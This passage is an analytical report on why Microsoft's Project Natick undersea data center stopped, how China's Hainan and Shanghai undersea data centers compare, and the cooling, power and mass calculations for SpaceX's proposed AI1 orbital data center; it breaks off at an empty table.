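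Cutler knew the project's engineering better than anyone, and Microsoft credits staff from its Cloud and Enterprise Group, among others, with helping to model its economics. But he was announcing the results of his own project in an article for Microsoft's own news site. Walsh's division would have ordered any further vessels, so she was in the best position to know why Microsoft was not ordering them. Her statement that nothing was under construction is therefore very reliable, but it does not explain why.

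The two Reuters sources gave the reasons for stopping, and they had less cause to flatter the project than Microsoft did. Because they are anonymous, it is hard to tell what they knew firsthand. Few people would know both what the vessel cost and what customers wanted. The sources might also have attended the same meetings and be repeating one explanation. Reuters presumably knows who they are, so their account deserves more weight than a rumor, but outsiders can check little of it.

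The "customers" in their account are hard to identify. Northern Isles had no paying customers, and there is no public record of Microsoft offering undersea capacity for sale. Customers may have turned the idea down in private, or the sources may have meant the Azure managers who would have had to buy the vessels and resell the computing. A refusal by managers would be better evidence of Microsoft's priorities than of market demand.

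The AI explanation also doesn't fit the timeline well. Brock's sources tied customers' preference for land to the acceleration of AI development, but the current AI boom began in late 2022. Microsoft did not follow the 2020 retrieval with a pilot, and DCD wrote in 2024 that Natick had already been quiet for a number of years. The boom is probably a better explanation for why Microsoft didn't revive the project than for why the company let it go quiet.

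### Whether 2020 and 2026 contradict each other

On the surface they do, since "economically practical" and more expensive than land can't both describe the same data center. But Cutler was talking about a threshold for server losses, and the Reuters sources were talking about total cost. A simplified version of the calculation shows how the two are connected:

cost per working server = total cost of the site ÷ average number of servers working

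The low failure rate reduces the cost per working server only by keeping more servers working. Cutting the average five-year loss from about 7 percent of servers to less than 1 percent lowers that cost by about 6 percent. If the vessel and marine work had added 30 percent to the cost of the site, the savings would not have covered the increase even if no server had ever failed.

A land operator also keeps nearly all its servers working, by paying technicians to repair them. Natick's reliability therefore made up for the lack of repairs and saved some wages, but it did not by itself make the sea cheaper than land. For Cutler's vessel to match the cost of a land data center, his model must have included a low enough price for everything else.

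That price is unknown because Microsoft never published the model, the cost of Northern Isles or its estimate for later copies. If Cutler assumed mass-produced vessels, his claim is compatible with the Reuters account, in which undersea data centers cost more than land ones but might have become cheaper at scale. If he meant that the next few vessels would already match land data centers on cost, either he or the Reuters sources were wrong. The first reading seems more likely because researchers planning a product normally estimate its cost when mass-produced, and Northern Isles was a single prototype from a submarine builder.

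The figure of tens of billions of dollars is even less informative without the model. The sources didn't say how much capacity it covered, so nobody can convert it into a cost per kilowatt. It could be the extra money Microsoft would have had to spend before undersea data centers became competitive, which would be a strong reason to stop. It could also be the total price of a large undersea fleet, much of which would have replaced spending on land-based data centers. In that case, the figure would mainly be a reason to worry about committing so much money to an unfamiliar design.

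### What the cooling was worth

The saving on cooling is easier to calculate, using Northern Isles' 240 kW and the PUE figures Cutler gave Microsoft Research (1.07 for the vessel and 1.125 for modern buildings on land).

Power used by the computers: 240 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 224.3 kW

Power a land building would need for them: 224.3 × 1.125 ≈ 252.3 kW

Saving: 252.3 − 240 ≈ 12.3 kW, or about 108 MWh over the 8,760 hours of a year

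Microsoft has not said what it paid for electricity, so the table shows the result at three assumed prices.

| Price per kWh | Saved per year | Saved in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $5,400 | $27,000 |
| 10 cents | $10,800 | $54,000 |
| 20 cents | $21,600 | $108,000 |

To get those savings, Microsoft needed a 12-meter steel pressure vessel. Microsoft says the crew lowered it with 10 winches, a crane, a gantry barge and a remotely operated vehicle. Deployment and retrieval each took a full day and needed unusually calm seas. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of savings would cover those two days only if the operation cost no more than $27,000 a day, and at that price nothing would be left to pay for the vessel.

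Building at a larger scale would have helped only a little. The same calculation for the 5-megawatt design gives about $225,000 a year for all twelve cylinders, or some $94,000 per cylinder over five years. The cylinders could share one trip out to sea, but each would still need its own pressure vessel.

Natick's advantage would have been much larger against an older data center. A chiller-cooled building with a typical PUE of 1.7 would use about 1,240 MWh a year more than Northern Isles for the same computing, which would cost $124,000 at 10 cents per kWh. Meyer wrote that cooling could account for as much as 40 percent of a data center's energy use, but in Microsoft's modern buildings all overhead came to about 11 percent. Engineers on land had already achieved most of the energy saving that first made the ocean attractive.

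Besides reducing electricity use, a vessel could save money by replacing a building and its cooling equipment. At the 70 cents per watt that Manousakis and colleagues reported, free-cooling equipment for 224 kW would cost about $157,000, nearly three times the five-year electricity saving at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But Northern Isles needed its own pumps and heat exchangers, so Microsoft would have saved only part of that $157,000. Any strong economic case must have depended on cheap vessels, cheap sites or a premium for location.

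### How the other selling points fared

Speed should have become more valuable during the AI boom. But the Northern Isles prototype took 19 months, which is within the 18 to 24 months that ServeTheHome gives for a traditional data center on land, although Nadella said that it had taken 90 days from start to finish.

The confusion probably arises because Microsoft, on its project page, counts the 90 days from the decision to build in one place and from when the data center leaves the factory in another. Only the second count matches what happened, since the team finished the vessel in May 2018 and lowered it on June 1. Microsoft had shown only that it could ship and install a finished data center quickly.

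Factory production would have shortened the wait for later vessels, but an operator can put factory-built modules on land too, as a ServeTheHome reader pointed out. Going offshore would help most if it avoided the delays of buying land and getting permits. But Cutler warned Microsoft Research that though the ocean looks like open space, it is "very carefully regulated."

The size of AI data centers made undersea data centers compare even less well with those on land. Data Center Frontier wrote in 2018 that Microsoft's plans might lead to undersea farms of 20 megawatts or more. In July 2026, Data Centre Magazine described a Microsoft campus on land that would add about 2 gigawatts over five to seven years. Matching that capacity on the same schedule would take more than 8,000 Northern Isles vessels, with three to five lowered every day. Even with the 5-megawatt design, Microsoft would need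 400 structures, or more than one a week.

Latency, the delay in getting an answer from a data center, was a better argument when applied to the computing of 2018. Cutler's example was a web page that needs about 200 exchanges with a data center 1,000 km away. Each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, so the page takes about 2 seconds to appear, while a nearby data center could deliver it almost at once. Lee expected AI to strengthen this argument because AI depended on the cloud.

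AI became less sensitive to distance than Lee expected. Training a large model requires huge amounts of communication between chips but almost none with the public, so the chips need to be close to one another more than to a city. A chatbot answers people directly, but it may take several seconds to write a reply, and placing it 200 km away instead of 4,000 km would save about 38 milliseconds per exchange. Some uses, such as controlling factory machines, still need short delays, but they don't need gigawatts of power.

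Avoiding fresh water remained an advantage. Microsoft said that data centers on land used up to 4.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate the computers in Northern Isles would have needed about 9.4 million liters a year. But operators can avoid using fresh water without sinking their servers. Meyer noted that Google already cooled a data center on the Finnish coast with seawater, and in 2020 Cutler said that Microsoft was looking for ways to do without fresh water on land.

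The last selling point was power, which is also central to SpaceX's case. Christian Belady, who managed Microsoft's infrastructure strategy, told Microsoft's news site that a data center with its own marine energy supply could go wherever there was a data cable and would not need costly backup generators. Microsoft never tested this, because Northern Isles ran on the Orkney grid.

### What outside experts thought

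Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, told ITPro that the sea was very attractive for cooling but less so for operations. He said an operator could not upgrade equipment there as easily as on land, which he thought a poor fit for "a very fast-changing world." He added that people already complain about servicing servers in tanks of liquid indoors.

Seymour's explanation matches the Reuters sources' account, but he was reasoning from general experience, so it does not confirm what happened inside Microsoft. ITPro added that workers would have to travel underwater to make repairs, but Microsoft's plan did not rely on such repairs.

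Some people in the industry had raised similar doubts before the results came in. In a 2018 discussion reported by Data Center Frontier, Jack Pouchet of the equipment maker Vertiv called the idea brilliant but "less than practical for most businesses." He suggested burying the container on land, where the ground a few feet down stays at 50 to 55 °F and workers could reach the servers through a shaft. Erich Sanchack of Digital Realty, which rents out data centers, saw risks in deploying the design widely. Samir Shah of BaseLayer was enthusiastic and thought the design solved the problems of space, cooling and latency together. The servers' later success did not refute the skeptics, who mainly doubted that the design would be practical for ordinary businesses.

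### What Microsoft kept

In 2021, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Facebook offered free licenses to hundreds of data center patents under the Low-Carbon Patent Pledge, including Microsoft's patents for a submerged data center. According to DCD, the licenses covered uses connected with generating, storing or distributing low-carbon energy, so an undersea data center running on ordinary grid power might not qualify. Later reports that called the patents "open-sourced" described the terms too broadly. The offer came seven months after Microsoft announced Natick's results, which suggests that the company did not expect the patents to protect a large business of its own.

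Microsoft linked Natick most directly to its research on liquid immersion, which it tried in the fluid-filled tank at Quincy. Immersion keeps air and moisture away from the electronics, and it can be done on land, where technicians can reach the tank. Seymour considered it technically more effective than direct-to-chip cooling, which also works on land and pipes liquid through a metal plate on each processor, but he thought direct-to-chip cooling was closer to market and more widely used.

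Lee, Fowers and Walsh described other lessons from Natick, but none of them gave an example of a change that Microsoft had made. Lee expected the project to improve disks, racks and cooling systems in normal data centers. Fowers hoped that Natick's good performance on an unreliable grid would let Microsoft spend less on backup power. Walsh said that her team had learned about vibration and how it affects servers, and would apply this elsewhere.

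Microsoft did not go on to run its data centers on land without staff. Computing's *Microsoft quietly shelved underwater datacentre project* reported that the company had stepped up its research into robots instead, but Walsh described a more modest purpose to DCD, saying that new servers were becoming very heavy and she wanted machines to help move them. When DCD asked about data centers without people, she replied that "we need people."

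## Commercial operation: undersea data centers in China

Two undersea data centers are running in China, one off Hainan and one off Shanghai. They are the best available test of whether Microsoft ended Project Natick because undersea computing cannot work as a business or because of the company's own circumstances.

Beijing Highlander Digital Technology develops both data centers with HiCloud, in which it holds a stake. Highlander is a listed company that earns most of its money from ship navigation and ocean-monitoring equipment.

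### Hainan

On November 24, 2023, a crew lowered the first commercial module to the seabed off Lingshui, in Hainan. The module weighs 1,300 metric tons, or 1,433 US tons, according to Moss (2023), *China deploys 1,400-ton commercial underwater data center*. It lies 35 m down, almost the same depth as Northern Isles did. It has 24 racks for up to 500 servers, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Activates World's First Commercial Underwater Data Centre in Hainan*. In February 2025, Highlander added a second module, 18 m long and with more than 400 servers, China Daily reported.

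Highlander did not say how much power either module supplies. State media's comparison with 60,000 traditional computers doesn't help, because nobody defined a traditional computer. Moss reports a more useful claim, that 100 such modules would save 122 million kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 139 kW per module. If a module has a PUE of 1.15 and replaces a building with a PUE of 1.5, it saves 0.35 kW for each kilowatt of computing, so it would hold about 400 kW of computers. Two modules would then supply roughly 0.8 MW.

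Highlander's half-year financial report, *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), contains the best financial evidence. The company invested 215.1 million yuan, about $30 million, in Hainan's first phase. It raised the money by selling convertible bonds to investors in 2020, so the state did not simply pay for the site. In the first half of 2025 the project produced a "benefit" of 2.77 million yuan, an annualized return of about 2.6 percent.

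That benefit is probably profit after depreciation. A Hainan subsidiary of Highlander that provides telecom services made a net profit of 2.81 million yuan in the same six months. This is so close to the project's figure that the subsidiary probably runs the site. The subsidiary's revenue was 11.8 million yuan, or about $1.7 million. If the equipment lasts 25 years, the lifetime given in Blackridge Research's *China Launches 1300-ton Commercial Undersea Data Center*, adding back depreciation brings the annual return to about 14 million yuan, and the site would pay for itself in about 15 years. Highlander describes Hainan as a demonstration project and presumably did not expect to make much from it. It recorded the project as meeting expectations.

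The service has paying customers, but it is harder to establish who they are. *Undersea data center proves its worth* (Chen, 2023) reported Highlander's statement that more than seven organizations had used the service, including China Telecom, Tencent and a science park in Sanya. The article appeared within a week of the module's installation, so these users had presumably tried earlier test equipment. By February 2025 Highlander had contracts with ten enterprises for work such as AI training, industrial simulation and game development.

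China Telecom is state-owned. Completing a marine-monitoring contract from the science park's development company tripled Highlander's revenue in early 2025, so the park is hardly an arm's-length customer. Tencent is the most interesting name because it is private and can buy computing almost anywhere. But outsiders don't know how much it bought or whether it bought again, so they can't tell whether it was only testing the service.

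Data from the Hainan modules could also help check Natick's reliability result, but there is no public count of failed servers. Highlander has said only that the site ran smoothly for more than two years. It wrote that in August 2025, when the first commercial module had been in the water for 21 months, so the claim must include earlier equipment. Highlander has a schedule for periodic maintenance, but there is no public record of anyone raising a module to repair or refill it.

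### Shanghai

The second site is about 10 km off Lingang, a development zone in Shanghai. HiCloud worked on it with a subsidiary of the state-owned China Communications Construction. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) describes a 32-meter steel platform above the water, with a 1,950-ton cabin of servers below.

The cabin is an upright cylinder 14 m across, with four floors of 48 racks each. Its exit is above the surface, so staff can walk in and replace a server, which means the site is not a lights-out data center. It is more like the base of a wind turbine with computers inside than like Northern Isles.

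Highlander said it stood the cabin upright because the seabed off Shanghai is shallow, so doubts about sealed modules were at most part of the reason for the change. But it also said it expected the exit to cut maintenance costs substantially, which suggests that it had not found it cheap to leave servers sealed on the seabed.

The site's first phase supplies 2.3 MW, according to *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026). It began running in February 2026 and entered full commercial operation in May. As of June, HiCloud had not started building the second phase, which Caixin Global expected to break ground later in the year. The two phases together have a planned capacity of 24 MW and a budget of 1.6 billion yuan ($226 million). Many reports exaggerate the site's size. Ammon News' *World’s first wind-powered underwater datacentre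 starts operating in China* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center has entered full* both gave the planned 24 MW as its capacity.

Even 2.3 MW is almost ten times the power of Northern Isles. It averages 12 kW for each of the 192 racks, about 60 percent of what a rack in Microsoft's vessel drew.

Tom's Hardware reported that the site houses nearly 2,000 servers, including clusters of AI chips from China Telecom and LinkWise. China Telecom's Shanghai branch and LinkWise signed on as partners in June 2025, before the site was finished. They may well be paying for space, but their use of the site is weak evidence of demand because they helped launch the project.

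### What the announced savings measure

Officials say that the Shanghai site uses 22.8 percent less electricity than a data center on land. This figure comes from the design, since Shanghai Municipal Government's *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (2025) gave it in October 2025, months before the servers were switched on. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) repeated it after the opening as though it described the running site.

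The site's PUE of 1.15 is also a design value, and it reveals what officials are comparing the site with:

PUE of the land building = 1.15 ÷ (1 − 0.228) ≈ 1.49

China's government wanted the country's data centers to average a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.5 by the end of 2025, so the Shanghai site does save electricity compared with an average Chinese data center on land. It would use about 2 percent more electricity than Microsoft's modern land data centers, which have a PUE of about 1.125. The German think tank MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers* describes the Hainan site as 40 to 60 percent more power-efficient than traditional facilities, but that figure also depends on a comparison with older facilities. A data center with a PUE of 1.0, the lowest possible, would be only 12.5 percent more efficient than Microsoft's.

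Developers also claim that the Shanghai site can save 61 million kilowatt-hours a year, according to ESG News' *China's $226 Million Undersea Data Center Cuts Land And Water Use*. The first phase would use about 20 million kilowatt-hours a year at full power, so it could not save that much. The claim is consistent with all 24 MW running at full power all year, which would save about 62 million kilowatt-hours. On the same assumptions, the first phase, the only part that exists, would save about 6 million.

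Caixin Global found that HiCloud buys its electricity through the state grid at about 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour, more than double what the wind farm's supply would cost directly, even though the data center is described as "directly powered by offshore wind." Cables do run from the wind farm to the cabin, with the grid and diesel generators as backup.

At that price, the 6 million kilowatt-hours saved on cooling are worth about 4.5 million yuan a year. Buying the first phase's 20 million kilowatt-hours at the wind farm's own cost would save at least 7.5 million yuan. HiCloud could therefore gain more from a change in electricity rules than from seawater cooling, which is some evidence that policy matters more to this business than engineering.

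### State support and scarce land

Public bodies support the undersea data centers in both Hainan and Shanghai. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Data hubs advance digital economy*, reported that Hainan's commission for state-owned assets backs the site there. In Shanghai, Lingang's administrative committee and its investment company signed the agreement with HiCloud that launched the project. Shenergy, an energy company owned by the city, is a partner, and China's main economic planning agency put the site on a national list of low-carbon demonstration projects. Caixin Global reported that the government had paid out millions in subsidies in Lingang as data centers drove up the district's demand for power. It is unclear how much of that money went to the undersea site.

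State ownership can't be the whole explanation, because the state also owns many data centers on land. The rules on building them may matter more. A policy from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) gave the city considerable influence over the size, location and energy use of data centers. Under such a system, it should be easier to get support for an undersea site, even if it costs more, because it needs less than a tenth of the usual land and no fresh water.

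Shanghai still has land for data centers. A list of approved projects from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) includes two in Lingang itself, each with 3,000 racks and 18 MW of power. One belongs to China Unicom, another state-owned telecom company.

The rest of China probably has too much data center capacity. The government aimed to have at least 60 percent of the country's rack space in use by the end of 2025, which suggests that much of it was idle. Power and sites are scarce near the big coastal cities, but operators may find other ways around that. In May 2026 China Telecom moved computing tasks from Lingang to a data center more than 4,000 km away in Xinjiang, cutting the Shanghai facility's power load by 75 percent. Such transfers are still experimental, but if they become routine, fewer customers will need computers near Shanghai, on land or under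 the sea.

### How small the undersea sites are

The table compares data centers running under the sea with approved and operating sites on land. The Hainan figures assume that the second module matches the first and that both hold about 400 kW of computers.

| Site | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Hainan, undersea | about 48 | perhaps 0.8 MW |
| Shanghai, undersea, first phase | 192 | 2.3 MW |
| One approved land data center in Lingang | 3,000 | 18 MW |
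| Baodi campus, Tianjin, on land | over 30,000 | not given |

The Baodi figure comes from 10jqka's *Awaiting Earnings Release From New AIDC Projects*, a broker's note on the campus's operator. That campus has about 125 times as many racks as both undersea sites combined. China's undersea data centers together would have less than a fifth of the power capacity of one approved building in Lingang, and about 0.15 percent of the 2 gigawatts Microsoft is adding at one campus. Even if HiCloud completes the second phase in Shanghai, the site will be only a third larger than the Lingang building.

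### What China does to the Reuters argument

The Chinese sites show that some organizations will pay for undersea computing and that investors will fund it, so Natick's end did not prove the idea commercially impossible. Brock's sources made the narrower claim that customers did not want to scale it up, and China's record so far is consistent with that. Highlander planned 100 modules in Hainan, and Blackridge Research expected the project to be complete by 2025. By early 2025 Highlander had installed two, 15 months apart, a pace at which the other 98 would take more than 120 years.

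The Chinese sites also support the Reuters point about repairs and upgrades. The developer with the most commercial experience of sealed modules built its next site with a door to let technicians in, which SpaceX can't do for a satellite. The Chinese sites provide little evidence on cost, because nobody has published what customers pay at either site or what they would have paid on land.

This evidence fits a supported niche better than a market created by the right location and policies. A stronger sign of such a market would be customers with no stake in the project choosing an undersea data center when they could have rented space on shore. The second phase in Shanghai could provide that evidence if HiCloud builds it and fills it with tenants from outside the partnership, particularly if HiCloud still has to pay the full grid price for power.

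A government that wanted computers in orbit for strategic reasons could probably sustain a niche there too. The capacity now running off Shanghai equals that of about 19 AI1 satellites, a plausible size for a demonstration project. SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites would need far more customers than undersea data centers have so far attracted with public support.

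## Heat calculations: cooling in seawater and in a vacuum

A sealed data center has to lose heat as fast as its computers produce it. Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so Northern Isles had to lose 240 kW around the clock. SpaceX's AI1 satellite, with 120 kW of average computing power, would have to lose at least half as much. Northern Isles could transfer its heat to the sea, while a satellite has to radiate it.

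### Seawater

Inside Northern Isles, air picked up heat from the servers and passed it to heat exchangers, which are metal surfaces with air on one side and water on the other. Pumps pushed seawater through the exchangers and back into the ocean. One formula gives the amount of water:

heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms a kilogram by 1 °C, about 3,990 joules for seawater. With Northern Isles' temperature rise of 0.8 °C, the flow must have been:

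240,000 ÷ (3,990 × 0.8) ≈ 75 kg per second

That is about 6,500 tons a day. For the same small rise in temperature, a liter of seawater absorbs about 3,400 times as much heat as a liter of air, so a fan would have to move about 250 cubic meters of air every second to carry off the same heat.

Moving the water takes little power because a submerged pump only has to overcome friction. If the pressure drop across the pipes and heat exchangers were half an atmosphere, a 70 percent efficient pump would draw about 5 kW, or a third of the roughly 16 kW the vessel used for everything except computing.

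Without a refrigerator, this method can't cool the air inside the vessel below the temperature of the sea outside. Orkney's cold water allowed Microsoft to supply its servers with air at 12 °C, but in a tropical sea at 30 °C, the same vessel would have supplied air warmer than 30 °C.

Biofouling, the growth of marine life on submerged surfaces, can also weaken the cooling. When Microsoft raised Northern Isles in 2020, the vessel had a thin coat of algae and barnacles. Growth on the hull does little harm, but inside a heat exchanger it narrows the channels and insulates the metal. A film of slime conducts heat about as poorly as still water. If each square meter of exchanger passed 5 kW, half a millimeter of slime would make the air side about 4 °C warmer, losing much of the 10 °C advantage the vessel had over land. Shipbuilders control biofouling with copper alloys, chlorine and fast-moving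 water. There is no public record of how much grew inside Microsoft's exchangers, but they cooled the servers for two years without being cleaned.

The warmed water mixed quickly with the surrounding sea. Cutler told Microsoft Research that the water a few meters downstream of the first prototype was only a few thousandths of a degree warmer. He also said that all the world's data centers together would warm the ocean by a few millionths of a degree a year. That estimate is probably too high. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts the power draw of data centers worldwide at about 52 GW. That much heat, spread through the whole ocean, would warm it by about 0.3 millionths of a degree a year.

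Cutler's actual concern was local warming, and he proposed to avoid it by spacing the vessels well apart in places with steady currents. That would be harder at the scale of AI data centers. With the same 0.8 °C rise in water temperature as Natick, removing a gigawatt of heat would take about 300 cubic meters of seawater per second, several times the average flow of the Thames.

### Radiating heat from a satellite

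A satellite's heat travels from the chips into metal plates with coolant running through them. Pumps carry the coolant to a radiator, which gives off the heat as infrared light. The formula for the seawater also applies to the coolant, but the satellite reuses a small amount of liquid. If AI1's coolant were water and warmed by 10 °C, the pumps would need to circulate about 2.9 kg a second.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that the radiator sheds:

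P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the surface's temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Emissivity, ε, measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

Natick's vessel could not have kept its servers cool enough in a vacuum. Its steel cylinder had an outer surface of about 120 m². If that whole surface had radiated 240 kW into space at an emissivity of 0.9, the steel would have reached a steady temperature of about 172 °C.

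AI1 therefore has a separate radiator. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* (2026) gives its area as up to 110 m², with redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. A flat panel has two faces, so the radiator's temperature depends on whether 110 m² is the area of the panel or the total area that radiates. At the average load, with no heat coming in from outside, the radiator would run at about 320 K (48 °C) if both faces of a 110 m² panel radiate, or about 380 K (109 °C) if the total radiating area is 110 m².

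The lower radiator temperature is almost certainly right. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) reports that SpaceX designed the radiator for about 1,400 watts per square meter, with both faces radiating. If that figure is the total for both faces, each face sheds 700 watts per square meter and the 110 m² radiator sheds 154 kW, close to AI1's peak computing power of 150 kW. If each face shed 1,400 watts per square meter, the radiator would be hotter than the chips can safely run.

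### Sunlight and Earth's infrared

A real radiator also absorbs heat. SpaceX plans to keep AI1's radiator edge-on to the sun. If one face turned fully toward the sun, a white coating that absorbed 20 percent of the light would take in about 30 kW. Tilted 5 degrees from edge-on, the same face would take in less than 3 kW.

Earth's heat is harder for the satellite to avoid. The planet emits about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At AI1's altitude of 600 km, each face of a radiator perpendicular to the ground would receive about a quarter of that and absorb about 54 watts per square meter. Together, the two faces would absorb 12 kW, a tenth of the average computing load.

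In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory more cautiously allows 150 watts per square meter for all absorbed heat. The table shows AI1's radiator temperature under each assumption, at an emissivity of 0.9.

| Heat to shed | Radiating surface | No absorbed heat | Earth's infrared only | Turyshev's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 220 m² (both faces) | 48 °C | 56 °C | 69 °C |
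| 150 kW | 220 m² (both faces) | 67 °C | 73 °C | 84 °C |
| 120 kW | 110 m² | 109 °C | 114 °C | 122 °C |
| 150 kW | 110 m² | 131 °C | 135 °C | 142 °C |

The 150 kW rows are relevant to steady operation as well as short peaks, because the pumps, lasers and other equipment also turn their share of the power into heat. AI1's solar panels supply 150 kW in total, according to Quartz (2026), so the steady load on the radiator will be between 120 and 150 kW.

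Turyshev also assumes that solar panels and other parts of the satellite block 15 percent of the radiator's view of space. With this blockage included, AI1's radiator would run at about 83 °C at 120 kW and 99 °C at 150 kW. SpaceX's design appears to have a comfortable thermal margin if its pointing works well, but very little under Turyshev's assumptions.

The International Space Station's cooling system sheds about 70 kW over 422 m², or 166 watts per square meter, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. AI1's radiator would have to shed more than eight times as much heat per square meter. Much of the difference comes from temperature, because the station's coolant runs only a few degrees above freezing. A radiator at 69 °C emits about 2.4 times as much heat as one at 3 °C, and the heat it absorbs offsets a smaller share of what it emits.

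Musk has answered doubts about cooling by saying that SpaceX already cools more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. That experience in building and pointing radiators is useful, but AI1 has to get rid of more heat than any Starlink satellite now in orbit.

### What a hotter radiator asks of the chips

A radiator's heat emission rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a modest increase in temperature allows a much smaller radiator. Raising the temperature from 350 K to 385 K cuts the required area by about a third, and raising it to 400 K cuts the area by 41 percent. Turyshev identifies hotter radiators and lighter solar panels as the two most effective ways to make an orbital data center lighter.

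The chips' maximum temperature limits how hot the radiator can run, because heat flows to the radiator only if the chips are hotter. The temperature drops as heat moves through the chip's packaging, into the metal plate, along the coolant loop and across the radiator panel. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that with ordinary liquid cooling and a radiator at 60 °C, Nvidia's chips, which have a limit of 105 °C, would reach 103 to 105 °C.

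If AI1 has a similar temperature drop of about 45 °C, its chips would run at about 100 °C on average, with Earth's infrared as the only outside heat. At peak load they would reach about 118 °C. SpaceX would have to reduce the drop to about 32 °C or slow the chips down. Gaalema and colleagues speculate that advanced cooling could reduce the drop to 25 °C, though it would probably add mass and complexity.

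Hot chips also do less work for their electricity. More current leaks through their transistors, and they need a higher voltage to run reliably. Gaalema and colleagues compare the energy needed to produce one token, the word fragment that a language model writes at each step:

| Radiator temperature | Chip speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 2.6 GHz | 0.204 J |
| 45 °C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J |
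| 60 °C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J |
| 85 °C | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J |

They extrapolated these figures from one published operating point for Nvidia's Rubin chip, at 45 °C, so those for other temperatures are rough. But the figures suggest that designers can go wrong by relying on the fourth-power law alone. Raising the radiator's temperature from 45 to 60 °C shrinks it from 41 to 34 percent of the solar array's area, but each token takes 29 percent more energy. To generate the same number of tokens, the hotter satellite would need 29 percent more solar panel area and a radiator about 7 percent larger.

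### The case for passive cooling

van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, is more optimistic and thinks a satellite might do without pumps. In passive cooling, a solid path of highly conductive material carries heat from the chips to the radiator. Van Berkel, of Eindhoven University of Technology, starts with Musk's statement that AI chips are designed to operate at 370 K (97 °C). At that temperature a perfect radiator sheds about 1,060 watts per square meter, so a 40 kW Starlink satellite would need 38 m² of radiating surface, or a 19 m² panel with two faces. Van Berkel finds it plausible to extend this to 100 kW.

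The same method gives a panel area of about 56 m² for AI1, half the size SpaceX has chosen. The area is this small because Van Berkel ignores emissivity, absorbed heat and heat transport. Including an emissivity of 0.9 and Earth's infrared increases the area by 18 percent, and Turyshev's assumptions increase it by 60 percent. Omitting heat transport matters more, because there is no temperature difference to move heat from the chip to the radiator if both are at 370 K.

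In pictures, the radiators on existing Starlink satellites look two to three times smaller than van Berkel's calculation requires. Van Berkel assumes 400 watts per square meter of solar panel, while SpaceX is designing AI1 around 250. At 250, the same Starlink would produce 25 kW of heat instead of 40, which would explain much of the mismatch. The pictures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that cooling is easier than the formula implies.

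Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) also considers cooling manageable. It estimates that passive carbon-fiber panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators of the space station's era. Prototype panels have shown the necessary material properties, but nobody has flown such a radiator at the size a data center needs. SpaceX has chosen pumped liquid for AI1, so its engineers apparently don't expect conduction through solid material to carry 120 kW yet.

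Pumped liquid brings a risk of leaks. Turyshev gives the chance that debris never punctures a radiator as:

P₀ = e^(−φ × A × t)

φ is the number of punctures expected per square meter per year, A the exposed area and t the time in years. If a 110 m² radiator had a 10 percent chance of a puncture during its life, a 2,500 m² radiator in the same orbit would have a 91 percent chance over the same period, so AI1's modest size is an advantage. Engineers can divide a large radiator into sections with separate shutoff valves, but the valves and spare tubing add mass.

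### Solar power and eclipse

Unlike Northern Isles, AI1 would generate its own electricity. Its solar panels would produce 250 watts per square meter, so it would need about 600 m² of them to supply 150 kW, more than five times the area of its radiator panel. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square meter, so SpaceX assumes the panels will convert about 18 percent of it into electricity, a modest efficiency.

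Forethought estimates that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. On its *STARMIND* page, SpaceX describes the energy supply as continuous.

Sunlight is not quite continuous in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km. Because Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at that altitude would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit for about three months a year. Bargatin and colleagues put the lowest dawn-dusk orbit that always avoids the shadow at about 1,600 km, well above the 1,002 km that the FCC has authorized. Turyshev's eclipse formula gives a longest eclipse of about 20 minutes in a 97-minute orbit at 600 km, and about 13 minutes at 1,002 km.

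To run at 150 kW through a 20-minute eclipse, AI1 would need about 50 kWh from its batteries. Batteries of the types Turyshev surveys would weigh between 300 and 540 kg, including a margin for aging. SpaceX could instead pause the computers in the shadow and lose roughly 4 percent of a year's work, which customers might accept for long jobs that can tolerate delays.

### Mass per kilowatt

The cooling and power calculations meet in one number, the kilograms that a company must launch for each kilowatt of computing. Turyshev works it out for 1 MW in a sunny orbit, assuming that the satellite needs 25 percent more power than its computers use:

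- **Solar panels:** 5,640 m², at 100 watts per kilogram, or 16.9 kg per kilowatt.
- **Radiator:** 2,500 m² at 350 K and 5 kg per square meter, or 12.5 kg per kilowatt.
- **Everything else:** structure, engines, communications, shielding and packaging for the computers, at 5 to 30 kg per kilowatt.

The total is 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. In October 2025, Musk used 100 kW per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt, in his "basic math" for orbital computing. Other designs include some with higher and some with lower mass per kilowatt than Musk's figure.

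| Design | kg per kilowatt | kW per ton |
|---|---|---|
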